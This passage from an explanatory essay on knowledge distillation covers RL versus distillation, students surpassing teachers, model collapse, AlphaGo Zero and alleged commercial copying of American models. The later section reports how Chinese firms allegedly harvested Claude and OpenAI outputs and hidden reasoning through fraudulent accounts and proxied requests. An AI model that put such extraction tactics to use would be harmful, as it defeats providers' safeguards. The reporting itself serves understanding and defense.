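Hu and his colleagues attributed the gain to what they call flexible reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning mostly followed a fixed series of steps. The distilled model's responses, like R1's, often contained words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which marked a check for errors or a change of approach. When the researchers blocked these words, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%. It sometimes switched to Chinese where it would normally have written them, which suggests that it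 had learned to change course, not just to use certain words. Blocking common words such as "but" can also damage a response in other ways, so the loss of flexibility may not explain the whole drop. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, a version the researchers published in July 2026, keeps the same explanation.

The two teams' conclusions conflict more than their results do. Hu and colleagues allowed at most eight attempts per problem, and Kim and colleagues' student also beat its base model when attempts were few. Eight attempts are too few to show whether the 920 examples expanded the range of problems the larger model could solve or only made it more reliable. The larger model may also have known more mathematics to begin with, and so mostly needed a better way of reasoning. On the evidence so far, a teacher's style can make a student much more reliable, but a lasting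 gain in the range of problems it can solve has appeared only with very large amounts of the teacher's text.

### What reinforcement learning does without a teacher

Kim and colleagues also offer an explanation of why reinforcement learning did so little for the hardest problems. Their method has the model attempt each question several times, often eight, and strengthens the attempts that succeed. If all eight fail, the question has no effect. When the model solves a question only twice in 256 attempts, all eight attempts fail about 94% of the time, so training rarely has a success to strengthen. Meanwhile, training on easier questions can eliminate the rare solution. The trained model never solved three of the 18 test questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

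A teacher can provide a solution even when the student could not have found it alone. After DeepSeek's distillation, only two of the 18 questions dropped to zero, but seven did for the student that had trained only on questions it could already solve. So a teacher helps with hard problems only if its outputs cover them.

Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that reinforcement learning only selects from what the base model already does. They trained the small base model on its own correct responses, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct responses from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 74.2%, close to the copy's own 74.8%. If reinforcement learning had only selected good responses the base model was already writing, both sets should have helped about equally. Instead, reinforcement learning had produced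 better responses, and distillation passed nearly all of the benefit to a model that hadn't done the exploring. This is a small-scale example of what the reply from the teacher describes.

Later results suggest that reinforcement learning can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was tested before and after this kind of training, with 16 attempts per problem. Its score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, from 36.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, and from 30.0% to 63.3% on a contest from November 2025. Out of 30 problems on each AIME set, it solved eight more on the 2024 set and eleven more on the 2025 set.

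These gains are large, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues. In their experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models, so 16 may be too few. Even if the base model would eventually catch up, the trained model is far more useful to anyone who can't make hundreds of attempts or can't recognize the right answer among them.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on a teacher's answers can work less well than reinforcement learning. They trained several language models on the same questions, using either method, and averaged accuracy over three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Distillation improved pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when k, the number of attempts,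 was high. This fits the way the two methods work. Ordinary distillation tends to spread a student's probability over many solutions, including some that it can't carry out well, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on solutions that have earned a reward.

DeepSeek found the opposite for accuracy, and the choice of teacher probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's small student learned from R1, which was built from a base model about 20 times the student's size. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, most students learned from a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Their tests were also easier than AIME, and in DeepSeek's own comparison a teacher added little on easy problems. A student gains most from a teacher that can solve problems the student would almost never solve in its own attempts. When the teacher is only moderately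 better, the student may get further by practicing.

Developers can combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Among the models small enough for Javaheri and colleagues to train both ways, with up to 3 billion parameters, the most accurate were those that went through distillation and then reinforcement learning. The teacher's examples had widened the range of problems that the students could sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to work on. The same order helped DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. According to the averages in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, the student scored 33.74% over the eight contests, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which another team made from it by reinforcement learning, scored 43.93%. The gain of about ten points came from practice, not from R1's outputs. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did better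 than the student on seven contests and worse on one.

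## Can distillation produce something the teacher lacked?

Some students outperform their teachers. R2, the premise that a student gets from its teacher no capability that the teacher lacked, can be true only if the extra ability came from somewhere else. Testing R2 means finding out what went into each such student's training besides one teacher's outputs.

### A second network of the same size

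Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students with exactly the same architecture as their teachers. The teacher first learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories from the correct labels. A new network with new random weights then trained on the same photographs, with the teacher's probabilities as its targets. These are the error rates on new photographs for four sizes of network, from smallest to largest:

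| Teacher | Student trained on the teacher's outputs | Student trained on outputs and labels |
|---|---|---|
| 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.68% |
| 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.93% |
| 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.50% |
| 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.41% |

Every student outperformed its teacher, and the students trained without any labels performed best. The smallest of these nearly matched the largest teacher, which had almost eight times as many parameters.

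The gains in the table are less reliable than they look. When the researchers retrained the smallest student from different random weights, its error was 17.61%, so chance can produce a difference half as large as the improvement. On an easier set of photographs with ten categories, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. When students taught further students, the improvements stopped after a few generations.

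The teacher had already trained on the same photographs and labels, so its outputs gave the student no new facts about them. The small probabilities that the teacher assigned to wrong categories do show which categories resemble each other. Furlanello and colleagues tested whether this information explained the student's advantage by shuffling those probabilities among the wrong categories, so that "truck" might get the share meant for "dog". All four students still beat their teachers, though by less, so information about similar categories explains only part of the gain.

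Researchers have found the effect again since 2018. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), Pham, Cho and colleagues used better-trained teachers and still raised accuracy on the 100-category photographs from 78.22% to 80.71%. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. A student of the teacher's size cut the error in the forces by about 10%, while the error in the energy hardly changed. This student trained on the true values as well as the teacher's outputs, and it surpassed the teacher only when the researchers changed the relative weights of the parts of the loss during training.

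### What the first network missed

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed an explanation in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), starting from a puzzle about ensembles. Ten networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, each scored about 81.5%, but the average of their outputs scored nearly 85%. The networks must have learned different things, although their training differed only by chance.

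They answer that most objects can be recognized in several ways, which they call views. Suppose that 80% of car photographs show both headlights and wheels, 10% show only headlights and 10% show only wheels. A network that happens to learn headlights first will classify 90% of its training photographs correctly. The other 10% are too few to teach it about wheels, so it memorizes them. Memorizing them doesn't help with new photographs, so it recognizes only 90% of new cars.

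Now suppose a student with different random weights trains on that network's outputs. Half the time, it also starts with headlights and ends up at 90%. The other half of the time, it starts with wheels. Some headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, so the teacher gives those photographs a small probability of being a cat. A student that looks only at wheels cannot reproduce that probability, so it learns headlights as well and then recognizes every car. The average score across both kinds of student is 95%.

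If this is right, the student learned about headlights from the teacher and about wheels from the photographs. R2 would be true, because the teacher passed on nothing it lacked, but the student would still end up with more than the teacher had.

Pham and colleagues object that if this explanation were right, later rounds would keep adding views. In a typical run on the ten-category photographs, accuracy rose from 95.57% for the teacher to 95.80% for the first student, but was only 95.58% and 95.62% for the next two. They suggest that the first student instead finds a "flatter" solution, a set of weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Such solutions often do better on new data. But on a third set of images, the first student's accuracy rose while its flatness got worse by both of their measures. Neither account fits all the results, but in both the improvement comes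 from a second round of training on the same data, and neither requires the teacher to have already had what the student gained.

### Averaging out mistakes

With several teachers, a student can also benefit from the fact that they make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

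0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a student that learns their majority answer is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of them. With five such teachers the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. If the three teachers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If three independent teachers are each right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

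Networks trained on the same data don't meet this condition well. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a summary of Allen-Zhu and Li's work, notes that an ensemble of 100 networks usually does no better than one of ten. If the errors were independent, adding networks should keep helping. The summary gives this as a reason to doubt that neural network ensembles succeed mainly by averaging out random errors.

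Human chess players come closer to the ideal because there are thousands of them and they make many different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in online games from a database of about a billion. For each network, they left out players above a certain rating. The networks had 50 million parameters and received the moves and results as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

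The outcome depended on how the network chose its moves. Imagine a position in which 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide equally among six bad ones. A network that has learned these frequencies perfectly and chooses at random according to them finds the best move 40% of the time, like the players. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T):

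| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |

Near zero, the network always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some step of this kind is necessary in their setting. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's average result is the average of its teachers' results, which cannot be higher than the best teacher's. In the experiment, one network trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot, as one would expect if the vote mainly removed blunders.

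A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Its training games contained less variety, so the researchers suspect that stronger players share more of their mistakes and that a vote can't remove shared mistakes. They also say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

Still, the first two networks had a capability that none of their teachers had. No player rated under 1,000 reliably plays at 1,500, even if some such player has made each of the good moves at some time. R2 is therefore false if it compares the student with each teacher separately. Someone could defend R2 by counting the whole crowd as one teacher whose answer is the majority vote. But nobody had played by that vote before the networks did, so until then the capability existed only in the sense that someone could have assembled it.

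### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023, OpenAI researchers tried the reverse of ordinary distillation, with a student much more capable than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems that surpass them, and used a small model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on a task with correct labels. It then labeled new examples, mistakes included, and a large model trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured success as

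performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, its student 75% and the comparison model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at about the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. But on chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, and when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students typically recovered around 10%.

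The student's extra ability came from its earlier training on text, and the weak labels mostly told it which task to do. Burns and colleagues say they didn't need the weak teacher to teach new capabilities, only to bring out what the strong model already knew. They also tested the largest models without weak labels. On several of seven tasks, these models did about as well from five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after full training on correct labels.

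A student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain nothing, because it would repeat all of the teacher's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its disagreement with the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 30% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and the student disagrees with it on 12% of the questions, all of which the teacher got wrong. The student is then wrong on 18%, a gain of 12 percentage points. Disagreeing where the teacher was right would cancel some of that gain, so disagreement helps only if the student has some other way to tell which answer is right.

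This experiment doesn't contradict R2, because the student's advantage didn't come from its teacher. But it shows that R2 implies little about what the student can do. A student can do things its teacher can't whenever it has already learned something from another source, as nearly all students that are language models now have.

### Copies of copies

When each model in a chain learns only from the one before it, with no outside input, the gains eventually stop. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, showed this for a kind of curve fitting that resembles the training of very wide networks. The method fits a curve to noisy points and penalizes jagged curves. It then replaces the original points with the curve's own values and fits again.

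One can describe the data as a sum of patterns, some broad and some fine. Each round multiplies the strength of a pattern by

d / (c + d)

where d is large for the patterns that the method favors and c is a positive number that reflects how strongly it smooths. The fraction is always less than 1. In the theory, c changes from round to round, but the effect is easy to see with c fixed at 1:

| | Broad pattern (d = 9) | Fine detail (d = 1) |
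|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 1 round of self-distillation | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| After 9 rounds | 0.35 | 0.001 |

Fine detail in noisy data is largely noise, so the first rounds can make the curve more accurate by removing it. Later rounds remove the real pattern too. In a test with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after a few rounds. Mobahi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in the accuracy of image classifiers over about ten rounds. The temporary gain came from the preference for smoothness that people had built into the training. The repeated rounds added no new information about the task.

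Models that generate text have a further problem, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the last one's output. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words, and a model generates 1,000 words for its successor. The chance that the word doesn't appear is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the successor learns only from that sample, it may never use the word, and no later generation can recover it. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the outputs become nearly uniform. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse.

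Researchers trained successive generations of a small language model, OPT-125m, starting with a collection of Wikipedia text. Each later generation trained on text that the previous one had generated. The models still learned part of the task but got worse at predicting real text, and they began to produce sentences that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers added a random 10% of the original text to each generation's training data, the damage was minor.

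The proof that collapse is inevitable assumes that each generation trains only on the newest model's output. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed an error in the formula for this assumption.) *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) drops the assumption and instead adds each generation's text to a growing collection that still includes the original data. Collapse then no longer occurs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small shares of generated text, but it is summarizing other people's experiments. Keeping the original data can prevent a loss of ability, but it gives later generations no ability beyond what a model could already learn from that data.

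### Copying a search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, also trained on data that it generated itself, and it got better instead of worse. It started from random weights and used no human games. Its network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats the following steps:

1. From the current position, a search program explores possible continuations, about 1,600 for each move of the game. It favors moves that the network considers likely and moves that have led to good positions so far, and it gradually shifts to moves that it has tried less often.
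2. Whenever the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there. The program uses this to update its opinion of the moves that led to that position.
3. The share of tries that each move received becomes the search's probability for that move, and the program chooses a move accordingly.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
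5. The network trains to match the search's probabilities and to predict the actual winner.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Step 5 includes ordinary distillation, with the search's probabilities as the soft targets. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 70% and another 30%. In the search, the first move turns out to lose several stones a few turns later, so it ends with 200 tries and the second move with 1,400. The targets are then 12.5% and 87.5%. By training on them, the network learns to give the second move a higher probability without the 1,600 tries that the search needed.

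The search plays much better than the network alone. DeepMind rated the finished program at 5,185 points with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The student in this loop is therefore weaker than its teacher, as we would expect from R2. The loop still makes progress, so R2 can hold at every step without holding for the whole sequence. It makes progress because each search starts from a better network than the last and is therefore a stronger teacher.

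The improvement comes from the rules of Go and a great deal of computing. The rules determine which position follows each move in the search, and who won each game the network trains on. Without those results, the network would train on its own estimates of who was ahead, and nothing would correct its errors. Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same scheme for the board game Hex, also in 2017, and named it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. AlphaZero, a later version of DeepMind's program, also learned chess, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as far surpassing the champion chess program Stockfish.

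### Learning from checked answers

Language models can use a similar loop when a program can check their answers. The model attempts each question several times. The program compares the final answers with known solutions, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. The model then trains only on its successful attempts and starts again.

Suppose the model solves each question in 20% of attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

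1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

so the model and the checker together can find a correct solution to about 83% of the questions. Training on those solutions makes similar ones more likely on the first try. If a round raises the rate from 20% to 30%, eight attempts in the next round will solve about 94%. The checker has the same role as the search in AlphaGo Zero: it turns a mediocre player into a better teacher.

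The 83% figure assumes that every question has the same 20% chance. A model could also average 20% by always solving one question in five and never solving the others. Eight attempts would still solve only 20% of the questions, and the loop would have nothing new to learn from. Real models are somewhere in between. Easy questions also supply most of the training data unless the engineers limit them. A question the model solves 90% of the time yields about seven correct solutions in eight attempts, while one it solves 5% of the time yields fewer than one on average.

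This may be why Kim and her colleagues' small model gained little from one round of training on its own correct responses but far more from reinforcement learning, which repeats the cycle many times. Developers also alternate reinforcement learning with distillation. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* that DeepSeek-R1 and several other models went through reinforcement learning more than once. Between rounds, the developers trained the original version on the improved model's reasoning, which gave the next round a better starting point.

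The loop can be no better than its checker. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. If a model is right 20% of the time, 20 correct and 8 wrong answers pass out of every 100, so 71% of its training examples are correct. If the checker accepted everything, the share would stay at 20%, and the loop would become the kind of self-copying that ends in collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models that revise their own text without reliable feedback usually stop improving within a few rounds.

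Cetin and colleagues found a way to use known answers even for questions that a model can't solve. They gave a teacher with 7 billion parameters the question and the solution, and asked only for an explanation that connected them. They rewarded explanations that raised the probability a student model assigned to the correct solution. They also penalized steps to which the student assigned a low probability when given only the question, because otherwise the teacher could have simply repeated the answer.

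Cetin and his colleagues then used explanations for about 17,000 problems to train a student with 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the teacher had. The student's average score on two mathematics tests and a science test rose from 53.2% to 73.2%. Another team's model of the same size, trained on reasoning from much larger models, averaged 71.5%. The model that Cetin's team had turned into the teacher averaged only 39.2% on the same tests when it had to solve the problems itself.

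So a student can perform far better than its teacher probably could unaided. But the correct solutions came from the dataset, and much of the student's skill came from its own earlier training. The teacher had also been trained briefly on a published collection of reasoning examples, which may have contributed something. The teacher added the steps between question and answer, and it could learn to write good ones because the reward measured whether they helped.

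### Copying as one step in a loop

AlphaGo Zero created a capability even in the most demanding sense, because the finished program played better than any human and any existing system. Although its network learned its moves by imitating a search, there was no strong player to copy at the start. The first network was random, and the search had only that network's guesses to guide it.

The search and the game results produce the improvement, and distillation stores it in the network's weights, where the next round can use it. Without the search, the network would be trained to imitate the move probabilities it already produces, and nothing would push those targets toward better moves. Without distillation, the search would still play better than the network alone, but each new search would start from the same weak network, so the gains wouldn't build up.

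The whole loop is therefore optimization that uses copying as one of its steps. By the test in R3, AlphaGo Zero's network is a student within each round, because its moves are scored by how well they agree with the search. Across rounds it counts as a first teacher, because the results of real games determine which moves the search ends up selecting. Similarly, a language model that learns from checked answers imitates text, but that text is selected for success at the task.

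A checker only selects from what the model can already write, so a single round of selection produces nothing new. Many rounds can, because each one selects from the output of an already improved model. For example, a player who picks at random among 100 moves at each turn has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of playing a particular sequence of 100 good moves. That is too unlikely to happen by luck, but a loop that improves the player a little at a time doesn't depend on the whole sequence appearing by chance.

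Students do surpass their teachers, so premise R2 of the reply from the teacher is weaker than it looked. It can't mean that a student never has a capability its teacher lacked. A safer version says that whatever a student has beyond its teachers must come from its data, its earlier training, the way engineers combine the teachers' outputs, or a test of success. A defender of the argument from distillation can cite AlphaGo Zero as a case of creation, but only by relying on the search and the game results, which are the parts of the training loop that are not distillation.

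## How far have companies got by copying rivals' models?

Some AI companies train their models on the outputs of a competitor's model, on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. Their results offer a rough test of whether a copy can equal or surpass the original. But outsiders don't know how much of a company's training data came from its rival, or how well its model would have done without that data.

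The main dispute is between American developers and the Chinese developers they accuse of distilling their models without permission.

### The alleged scale

Most of the figures come from the accusers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much larger figures followed in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

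| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

The total is about 190 million exchanges over five months, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of it.

These figures measure traffic rather than the number of training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

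Even so, the amounts of text are large. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example responses to train R1. If the three accused companies had shared the exchanges equally, each would have had about 8 to 21 times that much text. CNAS overstates the difference by calling it "orders of magnitude".

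OpenAI's accusations involve smaller numbers. It described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on the two busiest days, 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how often the attempts succeeded. The busiest days came too late to help train Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* says came out on 16 July. In November, OpenAI said it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

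The US government also publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, often openly. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and using those to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This confirms that the practice exists, but the dataset is far smaller than those Anthropic alleges.

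### The denials and defenses

China's Commerce Ministry had rejected the American accusations on 27 July, saying they had no basis in fact or law. According to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), the ministry also said that Chinese companies had long invested in basic research and that American companies distill Chinese models too. Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks that month. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

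Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Independent researchers found that K3's outputs closely resembled the hidden reasoning of two American models on certain prompts, but cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports.

### What the lag measures

Chinese AI is about three to six months behind the best American models, according to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, quoted in the article, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If both figures are right, distillation saves Chinese developers nearly three to six months.

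Later estimates of the lag are longer. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and warned that the gap could reach nine months. On an index that combines many tests, the leading public American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, although the index's makers had recently changed its methods. The estimates cover different models and aren't strictly comparable, but all put the American models ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones.

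A lag of this kind doesn't show that copying loses anything. Suppose an American company releases a model in January. A rival spends two months collecting its answers and two more training a student on them, then releases the student in May. The student can do everything its teacher can, but it arrives four months later. If the American company releases a better model in June, the student will be behind the newest model but still level with its teacher.

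The lag shows only that copiers have not overtaken the leader. To tell whether a student model has surpassed its teacher, we would have to compare it with the model it learned from and know what else went into its training.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of copying

Khan estimates how far behind Chinese companies would be if they had never distilled, which nobody can observe. Suppose a company is five months behind. Without copying, it might be nine months behind. Or it might be only six months behind, because good engineering made up for a shortage of chips. Outsiders see the same five-month lag in both cases.

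CNAS explains that measuring directly how much the copied data helped would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with that data and once without it. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Programming skill may be easier to copy, but Chinese developers may also have put their limited resources into the skills customers pay for. CNAS says both explanations predict the same pattern.

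It nevertheless considers the threat serious, arguing that well-funded companies in a fierce market would hardly invest so much in distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to believe that copying helps, but it doesn't show how much. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely.

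Companies also differ in talent and computing power. The Economist's article notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at a leading conference, but that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined. Copying can't fully make up for having fewer chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available to train on them.

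People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### When the outputs became harder to get

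In the autumn of 2026, American companies made their models' outputs harder to collect. Anthropic says its new measures reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. A Chinese researcher cited by the news site unwire.hk says it may now take ten attempts to get as much useful data as one used to yield. These restrictions serve as a rough experiment, because Chinese companies' progress should slow down if they had relied heavily on copying.

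The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people familiar with the matter who say that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation. But GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model on which Zhipu built its previous release, and larger models take more computing power to train. On 19 November, a US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. This may delay GLM-5.5 further, and it makes the effect of the safeguards harder to separate from the effect of the chip shortage.

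Even without the chip rule, a slowdown could make Chinese companies seem to have needed copying more than they did. A company that has organized its training around a rival's outputs will struggle when it loses them, but it might have done better if it had never relied on them. According to unwire.hk, a user of the social network X similarly argued that some Chinese teams had spent so much time and money on distillation that they noticed only after losing access how far their other research had fallen behind.

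### Can a follower take the lead?

The Economist's article compares Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, apparently holds a similar view. In July 2026, he told staff that ByteDance would not use distillation to improve its models. The Chinese technology blog LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, but that "it will be difficult to truly surpass". He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of this decision.

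Zhang's view is more credible because his decision had a downside for ByteDance. The decision also suggests that he thinks copying works well for keeping up. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

The water-skier comparison fits a company that only copies. A skier has no engine, but a company can train a student model on a rival's outputs and then improve it through reinforcement learning. Students trained this way have gone beyond what imitation alone gave them. Distillation doesn't prevent a follower from taking the lead this way, but the follower would need enough computing power and good enough ideas of its own.

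Chinese companies also have ideas of their own. Zhipu says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three to four times that size. This is the company's own claim, as is Moonshot's about Kimi K3. Neither claim rules out copying, because a developer can invent a better architecture and still train the model to imitate a rival's skills.

Some of what the accusers count as distillation isn't imitation either. Anthropic says that Zhipu and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers, and that Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and research new architectures. A model trained on another model's grades doesn't have to reproduce the grader's own answers. It could end up better than the grader if the grader can recognize good answers that it rarely produces itself. A company that uses Claude in its research benefits from Claude's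 abilities, but the resulting model may work in ways Claude never demonstrated.

### Exact reasoning or a summary

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users normally see only a summary. The company's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a more controlled internal study of how much the hidden reasoning adds to what a student model can learn.

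The researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from what a user would see, including final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with software tools. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning. After this stage, the student trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

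After both students went through further reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* makes clear that this means the computing used for inference, when a model works on an answer, not for training.

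OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning hidden, takes the results as a sign that protecting that reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results also suggest that practice can replace part of what the exact reasoning provides, since the student trained on summaries caught up at lower levels of computing power. Alternatively, the exact reasoning may have taught a longer way of working that helps only when the student has enough computing power to finish. The study can't show how much of either student's skill came from distillation itself, because both had a teacher.

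### Copying a model whose weights are secret

Anthropic and OpenAI let customers use their leading models but keep the weights private, so rivals who copy these models can't use the teacher's encoding in training, even if they know how to interpret networks. Commercial copying is therefore a good example for premise A2, that nothing about the teacher's encoding goes into the student's training. Even the exact reasoning in OpenAI's study is an output. Chinese companies have got whatever help copying gave them without anyone there understanding how the American models work inside.

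The American companies are ahead of the copiers even though they don't fully understand their own models' encodings, so we can't conclude that the copiers are behind because they lack this understanding. The American companies' known advantages are more chips and heavy spending on reinforcement learning, which are both part of the recipe for training a model.

Copying a rival's model may teach a company less about how to train one than doing its own research would. A model's answers show what it can do, but not how its makers trained it. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also worry that if AI models begin to build their own successors, the work may require sophisticated infrastructure, which a company that relied on distillation would not have.

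## Must the first teacher have come from optimization?

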